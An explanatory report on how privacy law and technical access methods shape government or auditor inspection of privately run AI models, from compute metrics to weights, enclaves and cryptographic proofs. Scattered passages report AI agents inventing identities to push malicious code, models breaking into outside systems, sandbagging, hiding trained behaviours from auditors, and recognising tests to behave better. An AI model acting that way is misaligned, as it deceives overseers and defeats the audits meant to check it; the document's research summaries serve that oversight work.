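# Privacy law and the inspection of privately run AI

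## Background: who would inspect AI models, and which privacy laws apply

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer loads and runs. A developer produces the weights by training the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Governments have begun to inspect models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. A more speculative proposal, which assumes that AI systems can be harmed, would have inspectors check whether anyone is mistreating them.

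The best-documented inspections so far have gone ahead by agreement. The harder case is when an official asks to examine a model on a private server and the host (whoever controls the machine) refuses. Whether the official can get access anyway depends on where the server is, whose information is on it, whether any statute gave the official the power to ask, and how much the official wants to see, from the answers to a few test questions up to the model's weights.

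### Who inspects, and why

Developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, and governments want to check it for themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in late July 2026 when an AI agent running on the model tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute tested the model with open internet access and without Anthropic's misuse filters, a setup ordinary customers do not get.

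Tests on those terms require the developer's cooperation. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations as of May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

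Some American states are moving from agreements towards legal obligations. California's SB 53 leaves frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Illinois also became the first state to require annual independent audits, which the law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires. An inspector in Illinois may therefore be a private auditor rather than a public official. The National Law Review lists federal agencies, state attorneys general and congressional committees among the bodies already applying older, general investigative powers to AI companies.

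### Four places a model can run

Inspection is simplest at a developer's own data centre, where the company owns the building, the weights and its internal records. The company can assert privacy rights in all of these, since the Fourth Amendment covers business premises as well as homes. Its users have a separate privacy interest in what they typed. Abdalla (2026) writes in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies may keep account details, prompts, whole conversation histories, and inferences about users drawn from them. An agent connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials. An official can test the weights without seeing any of this user data, but reading the logs may expose the private information of many people who don't know an inspection is under way.

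On a rented cloud, the company that owns the machines and the customer who runs the model are different parties, each with something to protect. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market. All three offer encryption, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers hold the keys themselves (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). They also sell confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while the processor is working on it, so that the cloud company's staff cannot read it. An official who goes to the cloud company can therefore expect to learn who the customer is, how they pay and how much computing they used, but the company may not have access to the model itself.

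A third possibility is a business customer's protected environment. A hospital or a bank may run a model inside a closed network, on its own machines or in a sealed-off part of someone else's cloud, so that confidential files never leave its control. The customer has rights in its systems, the patients or account holders have rights in their records, and a developer that licensed the weights will want them kept secret. The developer often can't see how the model is used inside the network. An official who examined the developer's copy would learn what the model can do as shipped, but not how the hospital has retrained it or what other systems the hospital has connected to it.

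Finally, a person can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on a home computer. No cloud company keeps a log and no outside users are involved, so usually only that person's privacy is at stake. That person has the strongest privacy claim of anyone on this list. The Fourth Amendment explicitly protects houses, and the Supreme Court said in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, that government has "greater latitude" to inspect commercial property without a warrant than to inspect homes.

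### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government from unreasonably searching or seizing people, their homes, their papers or their belongings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), courts find a search when the government obtains information by physically intruding on a protected place, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable. A seizure of property is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it, so carrying off a server is clearly a seizure. It is much less clear whether putting questions to a model is a search.

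A search must be reasonable, which ordinarily means that officials need a warrant. A warrant is a judge's or magistrate's permission to search a named place and seize named things. The magistrate must be neutral and have no part in the investigation. For a criminal warrant, the magistrate must also find probable cause, which EBSCO's *Search warrant requirement* defines as reliable facts indicating that a crime has occurred and that evidence of it is in a specific place. FindLaw notes that neither the Amendment nor the federal statutes define the phrase, so its meaning comes entirely from judges. An applicant must give the magistrate enough facts to reach an independent conclusion, rather than only a police officer's assurance.

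Probable cause is a poor fit for AI inspection. An official who wants to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon will usually not suspect a crime, because having a capable model is not generally a crime. Much of the relevant American law comes instead from building codes, workplace safety and other fields where inspectors visit people who are not suspected of wrongdoing.

The Amendment also binds only government, a limit that lawyers call the state action requirement. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court treated it as settled since 1921 that a private party's search, even a wrongful one, does not violate the Fourth Amendment. If a cloud company reads a customer's files for its own reasons, the customer may have a claim under the contract or a statute, but not under the Constitution. The same rule applies to private investigations of AI developers. METR, a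 research organisation that evaluates models, needed no warrant for the wide access to transcripts and staff that Anthropic gave it under a 2026 agreement, signed after Anthropic's models broke into outside computer systems during tests.

The Fourth Amendment also applies to a private party that searches mainly to help the government, because that party becomes the government's agent. Lower courts have no single test for when this happens. Lu argues that a law ordering cloud companies to look inside their customers' training data could well make those companies government agents.

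### Privacy statutes and Article 8

Privacy statutes bind the companies that hold the data. The main American example is the Stored Communications Act, which limits what online providers may disclose about their users. It also sets the legal process an investigator needs, from a subpoena up to a warrant, depending on the kind of information. Congress passed it partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect data on a computer someone else operates. The fear had a basis in the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person loses Fourth Amendment protection for information voluntarily given to another party. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in 2018, in a case about mobile phone location records. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court that had decided whether chatbot users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their conversations.

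The statute may matter more than the Constitution for those conversations, if it applies to AI companies at all. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, and that both prompts and the model's replies count as the contents of communications. One piece of evidence is a federal warrant to OpenAI whose supporting affidavit cited the Act. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have just pasted in the usual wording, so the warrant is weak evidence of the government's view. The argument from how courts have treated search queries and web forms is stronger. If Pfefferkorn is right, a developer could not give an inspector its users' chats merely because it wanted to. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader, covering nearly every kind of personal data and binding most public bodies as well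 as companies.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is the nearest European equivalent of the Fourth Amendment. It binds the Convention's member states, including the United Kingdom, and guarantees respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. An American court asks whether there was a search and, if so, looks for a warrant or a recognised exception. Article 8 instead allows a public authority to interfere with private life if it acts in accordance with the law, for one of a list of purposes that includes national security and public safety, and only so far as is necessary in a democratic society. A judge's prior approval counts heavily in that assessment, but the text of Article 8 does not require it.

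### What it means for privacy law to "block" an inspection

In the strongest sense, a law "blocks" an inspection if it forbids anyone to carry it out, whatever legal authorisation they have. Such bans are rare. American law comes closest with its prohibition of general warrants, which let officials search indiscriminately until they find something. These warrants are invalid even if a judge has signed them. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that geofence warrants are general warrants. A geofence warrant makes a technology company identify every phone that was near a given place at a given time. The ruling came before the Supreme Court took up such warrants in *Chatrie v. United States* in 2026. An order to search every server in a data centre for anything dangerous would invite the same objection.

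Far more often, the official can go in but needs a judge's approval first. The main example is *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), about housing inspections. The Supreme Court held that an occupant who objects can insist on a warrant, but it also approved a special administrative warrant that does not require suspicion of a crime. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* traces what followed. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down an ordinance that let police demand hotel guest registers on the spot and threatened hoteliers who refused with up to six months in jail. It held that hoteliers must have the chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face a penalty. If the host turned the official away, rules like these would lead to a delay and a hearing, but they would not keep the model closed permanently.

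Privacy law can also allow an inspection but limit what the inspector may see, copy or keep. Lu proposes such a limit for cloud computing, under which the government could see routine figures on processing power and training time but not the customer's data. This kind of limit is probably the most important in practice for AI, because an inspector can learn a lot without opening any user's records. When Anthropic looked for further break-ins by its models, it searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training. Such records raise questions of trade secrecy, but they contain far less private information about people than customer chat logs do.

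### When the agency has no power to inspect

A host can also successfully refuse an inspection on grounds unrelated to privacy if the agency lacks legal authority to demand it. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, a federal agency may not make or enforce an inspection or any other investigative demand "except as authorized by law". According to a Justice Department report to Congress, agencies' power to issue subpoenas likewise comes from Congress and is limited by statute. An agency without such authority can still ask for an inspection, but the host can decline without giving a reason, and no court will consider whether the inspection would have been an unreasonable search.

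The federal government has little or no statutory power to compel testing of AI models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) reviewed the statutes a president might use to force developers to submit models for vetting and found none that fits. The closest they found is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to require AI testing, under an order that President Trump rescinded in 2025. One part of the Act lets the government gather information from firms, including by inspecting their books, records and properties, but Ball and Frazier read it as a tool for finding weak points in the country's industrial base. The Institute for Law & AI was more hopeful in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) and counted the Act among the promising options, but it too thought that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need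 new legislation. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models does not provide the power to compel testing, because the review it sets up is voluntary, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes.

The gap affects regulators more than police. A detective with probable cause to believe that a server holds evidence of a crime can apply for an ordinary warrant without relying on an AI statute.

Congress could fill the gap for regulators by passing a law, but a law cannot remove a constitutional limit. The standard example is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). Congress had expressly authorized federal safety inspectors to enter workplaces without a warrant. After one business owner refused to let an inspector in, the Supreme Court held that the provision violated the Fourth Amendment. An AI inspection law that allowed inspections without a warrant could fail in the same way.

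The two obstacles are harder to separate under Article 8. An interference with private life must have a basis in law, so an inspector who enters protected premises without statutory power has already breached the right to privacy. The European Union's AI Act includes powers to examine AI models, so argument there can move more quickly to whether a particular inspection is necessary and what safeguards apply.

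## What an inspector needs to see

How much an inspection intrudes on privacy depends on what the inspector has to look at. An inspector learns almost nothing about the people who use a data centre's models by reading its billing records, but may learn a great deal about them from a chatbot's logs. Those logs may still show little about what the model can do.

### The ladder of access

Compute metrics are the least revealing material. They show how much computing a customer used and when, but not the content of the work, and cloud companies already keep them for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic among the figures available today. In one set of tests, software using signals like these distinguished AI training from other computing jobs with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against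 a customer who disguises the work. The metrics can show that someone has trained a large model, but not what the model can do. A cloud company's records also don't cover computers that the developer owns.

The privacy interest in these figures is mostly commercial, since a rival would like to know the size and timing of a training run. The figures become more personal when they cover the use of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that monitoring each query directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run.

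An inspector also needs the developer's safety documents: its test results, descriptions of its safeguards, and lists of known weaknesses. From these, the inspector can learn where to look and whether the developer reported only results obtained with its safeguards switched on. The secrets in them are again mainly commercial, though full transcripts of the developer's own tests can contain hazardous details, such as information about specific pathogens. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests redacting such passages or showing them only to evaluators with strong security.

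With black-box access, the inspector sends the model questions and reads the answers. This is the most direct test of a dangerous ability, because the inspector can ask for help with an attack and judge how good the help is. It works better if the developer first removes the refusals and filters, which can hide what the model would otherwise do. The inspector writes the questions, so the test uses no customer conversations.

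White-box access lets the inspector retrain the model and see its weights and its activations (the numbers passing through it as it works). Intermediate levels of access show less, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Even those probabilities can let a clever outsider work out the model's size and parts of its design. Full white-box access puts the weights, the developer's most valuable secret, at risk. It is much less of a threat to users because the weights hold no log of who asked what, although a model can sometimes reproduce fragments of the text it learned from.

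Training data shows what a model may have learned, including how much of the material could help with weapons as well as legitimate research. It can also expose problems that questioning the finished model misses, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found with models secretly trained to favour one politician. Training data affects more people than anything else on the ladder except user records, because so much of it comes from the internet. But an inspector can often make do with a summary. Charnock and colleagues describe a scale of disclosure that starts with lists of excluded topics, moves on to the proportion of risky material, and ends with controlled searches of the data.

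### When an inspection needs user records

Even the highest level of access on that scale does not include user records such as customers' conversations, although Charnock and colleagues list what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities might receive down to the thresholds of individual safety filters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) has an earlier and equally broad list, which covers source code, training data and internal test results but not chat logs. Neither paper tested whether logs would help. Still, these researchers were arguing for more access than auditors usually get, so they would have had every reason to ask for logs if they thought capability testing depended on them.

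The omission makes sense because what a model can do depends on its weights and the tools connected to it, while logs record only what customers asked. A model might be able to help design a pathogen even if no customer has ever asked about it.

Testing a model can't show whether someone has already used it to break into a bank. To find that out, somebody has to look at the records. The company could search them for signs of the attack and give the official only the matching accounts, or only a count of them, but the official would then be relying on the company's search.

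Personal data memorised by the model is a second case. An inspector can type the opening of a letter and see whether the model continues with somebody's name and address, but then needs to check the answer against the training data. If a company trained its model on customers' chats, or a hospital retrained one on patients' files, privacy law protects that data. A program inside the hospital could compare the model's answers with the files and report only the number of matches.

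An inspector with poor access to a model can also need more records about people. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) explains an AI system's decisions from past inputs and outputs, without querying the system again. One of its examples is a tool that filters job applicants. To use this method on a real employer's system, an inspector would need the applicants' details. With black-box access, the inspector could submit invented CVs instead.

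### What black-box tests miss

Inspectors have more reason to ask for a model's weights if black-box testing is inadequate, but developers have more to fear from inspectors who ask for them. In 2024, black-box testing was nearly all that outside auditors were allowed to do. Casper and colleagues argued that it was inadequate, because a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, and auditors find only the failures they think to look for. Their example was a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Sample conversations can show that it does this, but can't rule it out. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, that is much stronger evidence that it doesn't.

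The 2024 paper was a survey and an argument, and later experiments support it best on retraining. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested methods for making models forget hazardous biology against methods for recovering that knowledge. Five of the recovery methods worked through the model's inputs and six altered the model itself. Fine-tuning, which is brief extra training, was especially effective. A model that looks safe when questioned may therefore become dangerous again if someone retrains it, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do.

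Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran a test closer to a real inspection, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which would deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by questioning the models, reading transcripts and examining activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

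Both white-box and black-box access scored poorly. The most useful result came from retraining, where a single correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method was better at revealing what a model could do than at proving it had been sandbagging. An inspector interested in dangerous capabilities usually cares more about what the model can do. But this was one team testing a handful of models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models which underperform for reasons of their own may be harder to expose.

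The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools did worse. On some of the easier models they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on harder ones they helped little or hindered the agent.

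Part of the problem was the investigating agent, which ran on a small model and sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good white-box evidence. A skilled human might do better. But results were uneven again in a later study, *How to train your model organism* (2026), which used models with planted medical biases. All three white-box tools helped an auditing agent find a racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding an age bias.

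Another reason not to rely too heavily on questioning is that capable models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a clean result is then no longer strong evidence of safety. It proposes checking whether the model's activations show that it can tell a test from real use.

An official who wants to find suppressed abilities has a good case for white-box access, and the most valuable part of that access is permission to retrain a copy of the model. The case for reading activations is currently weaker. None of these experiments needed customer records, because they used research models that had no customers.

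### Testing inside a secure enclave

Developers may still refuse to hand over weights, and inspectors may not want to reveal their test questions in case developers train models to pass them. One way round this is a secure enclave, the sealed-off part of a computer that makes confidential computing possible. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype inspection that works as follows:

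1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a set of test questions and the code to run them.
2. The enclave starts up, and the chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running. This is called an attestation.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, and releases a single overall score.
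5. A second attestation ties the score to digital fingerprints of the model and the test, and goes into a public log.

The enclave hides the model's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. The prototype was slow and expensive, partly because it ran on an ordinary processor rather than the specialised chips (GPUs) that normally run AI. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable machine without one, and 12 cents on a GPU. Because memory was limited, the researchers also had to compress an already small model, which lost some accuracy.

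GPU enclaves have since removed most of that slowdown. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1–3% for running models on the newer B200, if the software is set up properly, and 10–13% for training across eight chips. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and they did not test security. Their machine held eight GPUs, whereas the largest training runs use thousands. These figures suggest that testing a finished model in an enclave is practical, but they don't show whether an enclave could cover its whole training.

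Developers can use enclaves to certify more than test scores. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a developer prove to a regulator how it fine-tuned or evaluated a model without revealing the model or the data. The system slowed common operations by less than 11%. Their security analysis does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a computer's memory and its slot. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as cheap, simple and able to defeat the latest protections from all three big chipmakers. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the same data at the same memory address always looks the same after encryption, so an eavesdropper can match patterns and extract secrets. A proper repair needs new hardware. The attacker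 needs physical access to the machine, which is difficult to get in a guarded data centre, but a developer under inspection may own the data centre. A developer that extracted the chip's signing key could forge the attestation, so an inspector would do better to use a machine in a building the developer doesn't own.

### Cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector does not have to trust the hardware. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one set of weights without disclosing them. The inspector then sends a question, and the developer returns the model's answer with a proof that the answer came from those weights. The inspector checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

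The obstacle has been the time it takes to produce the proof. *DiFR* (2025) estimates 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), based on an early system called zkLLM. The system in *Sable* (2026) is much faster, needing 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model would take 30 to 50 seconds. Some of the improvement comes from a faster chip, and some from proving a whole answer at once instead of starting again for every new token, a practice described in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

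Proof systems usually have a drawback. *Sable*'s proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the weights stay hidden, although a competing system, FlashProve, does hide them at a similar speed. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) produces a proof in milliseconds, where zkLLM took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it reveals a small part of the weights to the person checking.

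Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because training is much longer and more complicated than answering a question, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning took about 17 seconds, so ten thousand steps would take roughly two days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs in 41 to 59 seconds for models roughly a hundred times larger than the largest handled by the earlier systems in its comparison. These proofs certify how well the finished model performs, not what happened at each training step, so they could not show that a developer had left out a forbidden dataset.

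All of these are research prototypes. Even a perfect proof covers only the model the developer committed to, so an inspector would still need a way to confirm that customers use the same model.

### Reading rooms and remote access

The low-tech alternative is for the developer to set up a room on its own premises with a computer that can't connect to the outside. The inspector reads documents or examines the model there and leaves without a copy. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues note that document review rooms and escorts are routine in other industries. Both papers offer these measures only as recommendations for AI, though there is no technical barrier to adopting them.

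Inspection in a reading room mostly takes people's time, and inspectors tend not to get enough of it. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A reading room also can't stop inspectors from remembering what they saw, so someone who visits several competing developers may carry ideas between them without meaning to.

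A developer can give an inspector remote access by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the inspector run approved tests through a controlled connection. Some developers already offer customers a limited form of this for fine-tuning. Designing a connection that gives an inspector real freedom is harder, because someone could reconstruct parts of the model from the results of enough well-chosen tests. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors practise on a mock model and then submit their finished tests to run on the real one.

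### Hardware that reports only totals

The least revealing check would come from a meter on the chip that counts calculations and reports the total. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could do the counting, but they are meant to help engineers find faults, and a host who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. A tamper-resistant version is still a proposal. One design would use less than 1% of the chip's transistors, but Ansari found no working prototype in the literature. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

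### A worked example: did the training run cross the threshold?

Suppose a law applies only to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An inspector wants to know whether a developer's latest training run exceeded it, and the developer doesn't want to reveal anything else.

The total is the number of chips, multiplied by the calculations each performs per second, multiplied by the running time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips, each averaging $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations per second, for 30 days:

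$$10^4 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (2.6 \times 10^6) \approx 1.04 \times 10^{25}$$

This run is just over the line. Billing records alone would sometimes be enough to show that a run is under it. If each chip can manage at most $10^{15}$ calculations per second, then 3,000 of them running for 30 days can't have done more than about $7.8 \times 10^{24}$, which is under the line. For the larger run, the records give only an upper limit of $2.6 \times 10^{25}$, so the inspector also needs to know how much of their capacity the chips used.

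The developer could feed that figure and the cloud company's billing records into an enclave. A published program inside would multiply them, compare the result with $10^{25}$, and release only "yes" or "no", with an attestation that this program produced the answer. The inspector would learn nothing about the model's design, its data or the exact size of the run, which may affect whether the check counts as a search. The law would have to fix the threshold in advance, because an inspector free to repeat the check with different thresholds could halve the range of possible totals each time and soon work out the actual total.

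An inspector could try this with existing technology, but the enclave guarantees only the arithmetic. It can't verify that the developer entered honest figures or included any part of the run carried out on its own machines. Tamper-resistant meters, once they exist, would help keep the figures honest, but they would not help with models that become powerful without exceeding the training threshold. A developer can stay under it by starting from someone else's model, training a small model on a larger one's answers, or having the finished model use more computing on each question. Ansari illustrates this with an ability that might take $10^{26}$ training calculations in one design but only $10^{24}$ in another that uses more computing to answer. The enclave could therefore correctly report that a training run was under the threshold even if the model was dangerous.

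## When looking at digital material counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment does not cover an inspection that is neither a search nor a seizure, however unwelcome it is. Most of the law on how the two American tests for a search apply to digital material comes from criminal cases about phones.

### Physical intrusion and expectations of privacy

Under the older test, a search is a physical intrusion on someone's property to get information. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed its movements for 28 days. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because police had trespassed on the car to learn where it went.

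The other test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded Charles Katz's side of his calls. They never entered the booth, and Katz didn't own it, but the Court still found a search. Courts now use the test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. The majority also said that the Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public.

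An inspection counts as a search if it meets either test. An inspector who plugs a drive into a developer's server and copies a file has physically intruded on the developer's property. An inspector who gets the same file from a cloud company may never touch anything the developer owns, so the developer would have to rely on *Katz*.

### Phones, bank records and the third-party doctrine

In *Riley v. California* (2014), police had looked through the phones of people they had arrested, relying on an old rule that lets officers go through an arrested person's pockets and bags. Both sides agreed that looking through a phone is a search, but they disputed whether the rule allowed it. The Court unanimously held that it did not, because a phone holds vastly more personal information than a handbag. *Riley* showed that the Court would not apply a rule about physical objects to digital ones without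 asking whether it still made sense.

The phones in *Riley* were in the suspects' possession, but much AI material sits on a computer that somebody else owns, which makes the third-party doctrine relevant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the numbers a person dials, which the phone company can see. The Court reasoned that people who reveal their affairs to a company take the risk that the company will tell the government.

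Applied literally, that reasoning would cover almost everything in the cloud. The Court declined to extend it that far in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to, which showed roughly where he had been. By five votes to four, the Court found that this was a search even though the phone companies held the records. It thought the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people don't really choose to share them, since a phone generates them automatically and it is hard to live without one. The Court called its decision narrow and left open whether obtaining less than a week of such records would also be a search.

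### *Chatrie v. United States*

Eight years later the Court took up that open question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man had stolen $195,000 in a robbery at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, but the robber appeared to have been on a phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant for the area within 150 metres of the building. The warrant covered data from Location History, an optional Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

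Google first gave the police data without names for the 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of each one's movements, including movements outside the circle. The police then chose three of the nine, and Google identified them as Okello Chatrie and two others.

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning.

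The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that the Amendment has never required an intrusion to reach some level of seriousness. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Whether something is a search also can't depend on what the police find, because they don't know that when they start.

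The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. Kagan pointed out that Google prompted users repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. The prompts didn't explain how often Google would record users' locations or that the government might get the records. A rule based on popularity would also be unworkable, since nobody could say what percentage of users had to sign up before the choice stopped being voluntary.

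Kagan objected more broadly that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. Sending an email, uploading a photo and adding a calendar entry all put private material on a company's servers. If opting in were enough to remove protection, very little on a phone would be protected. Kagan compared Location History to a personal journal, and to the emails, documents and photographs that users reasonably regard as their own wherever a company stores them.

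The comparison with documents is the part of the opinion most useful to an AI company or its users, but it is an illustration. The Court's holding concerns the location of mobile phones.

Gorsuch would have abandoned the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution and gives judges nothing to apply. He would ask whether the material counts as a person's "papers" or "effects", the words the Fourth Amendment uses, and whether the government searched it. Under Google's terms, Location History was the user's information, which users could edit, export or delete, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. Gorsuch concluded that the data belonged to Chatrie, much as a car still belongs to a driver who has handed the keys to a valet, and that the police searched it when they made Google look through it.

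Justice Alito, dissenting, first objected that the Court should not have decided the case, and Justice Thomas joined that part of his opinion. The police had relied on a warrant, so Chatrie would probably lose anyway under the rule that lets courts admit evidence obtained in good faith. Google had also moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. On the main question, Alito thought that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the data, and that two hours centred on a credit union revealed far less than the 127 days of records obtained in *Carpenter*. He asked how courts were now supposed to distinguish location data from bank records, Amazon purchases or Google searches. Justice Barrett joined most of this second part. In her own short dissent, she accepted *Carpenter* but thought that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public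 movements he had disclosed to Google.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that had heard the case, must now consider whether there was probable cause at each of the three steps and whether the warrant described each step precisely enough. The majority also left the good-faith question to that court and said police could still act without a warrant in an emergency. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful because the police rather than a magistrate chose whose data to examine.

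The Court also did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, says the decision resolves significant uncertainty about data in the cloud. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the decision raises as many questions as it answers and casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. The second reading seems closer to the opinion, which leaves the doctrine in place but gives lower courts little guidance on what it still covers.

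### What a company can claim

*Riley*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* all involved individuals, but the host of a powerful model is usually a company. Companies also have Fourth Amendment rights. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the owner of a locked commercial warehouse refused to let a fire inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for refusing.

A decade later, in *G.M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977), tax agents collecting a debt seized a company's cars from streets and other open places, then entered its office without a warrant and took its books and records. The Court upheld the seizure of the cars but held that entering the office violated the Fourth Amendment. It also said that a business, by its nature, may open itself to intrusions that would be unacceptable in private life.

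*Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) shows how much weaker a company's position can be. Dow closely guarded its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan and regarded the layout as a trade secret. When it refused the Environmental Protection Agency a second visit, the agency didn't get a warrant but hired a commercial photographer to photograph the plant from an aeroplane with a precision mapping camera. The Court held by five votes to four that this was not a search. It treated the spaces between the buildings as more like an open field than the yard around a house, and it did not accept that trade secret law sets the limits of the Fourth Amendment. But it said that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings, and that using more sophisticated equipment, such as satellite technology the public can't normally buy, might require a warrant.

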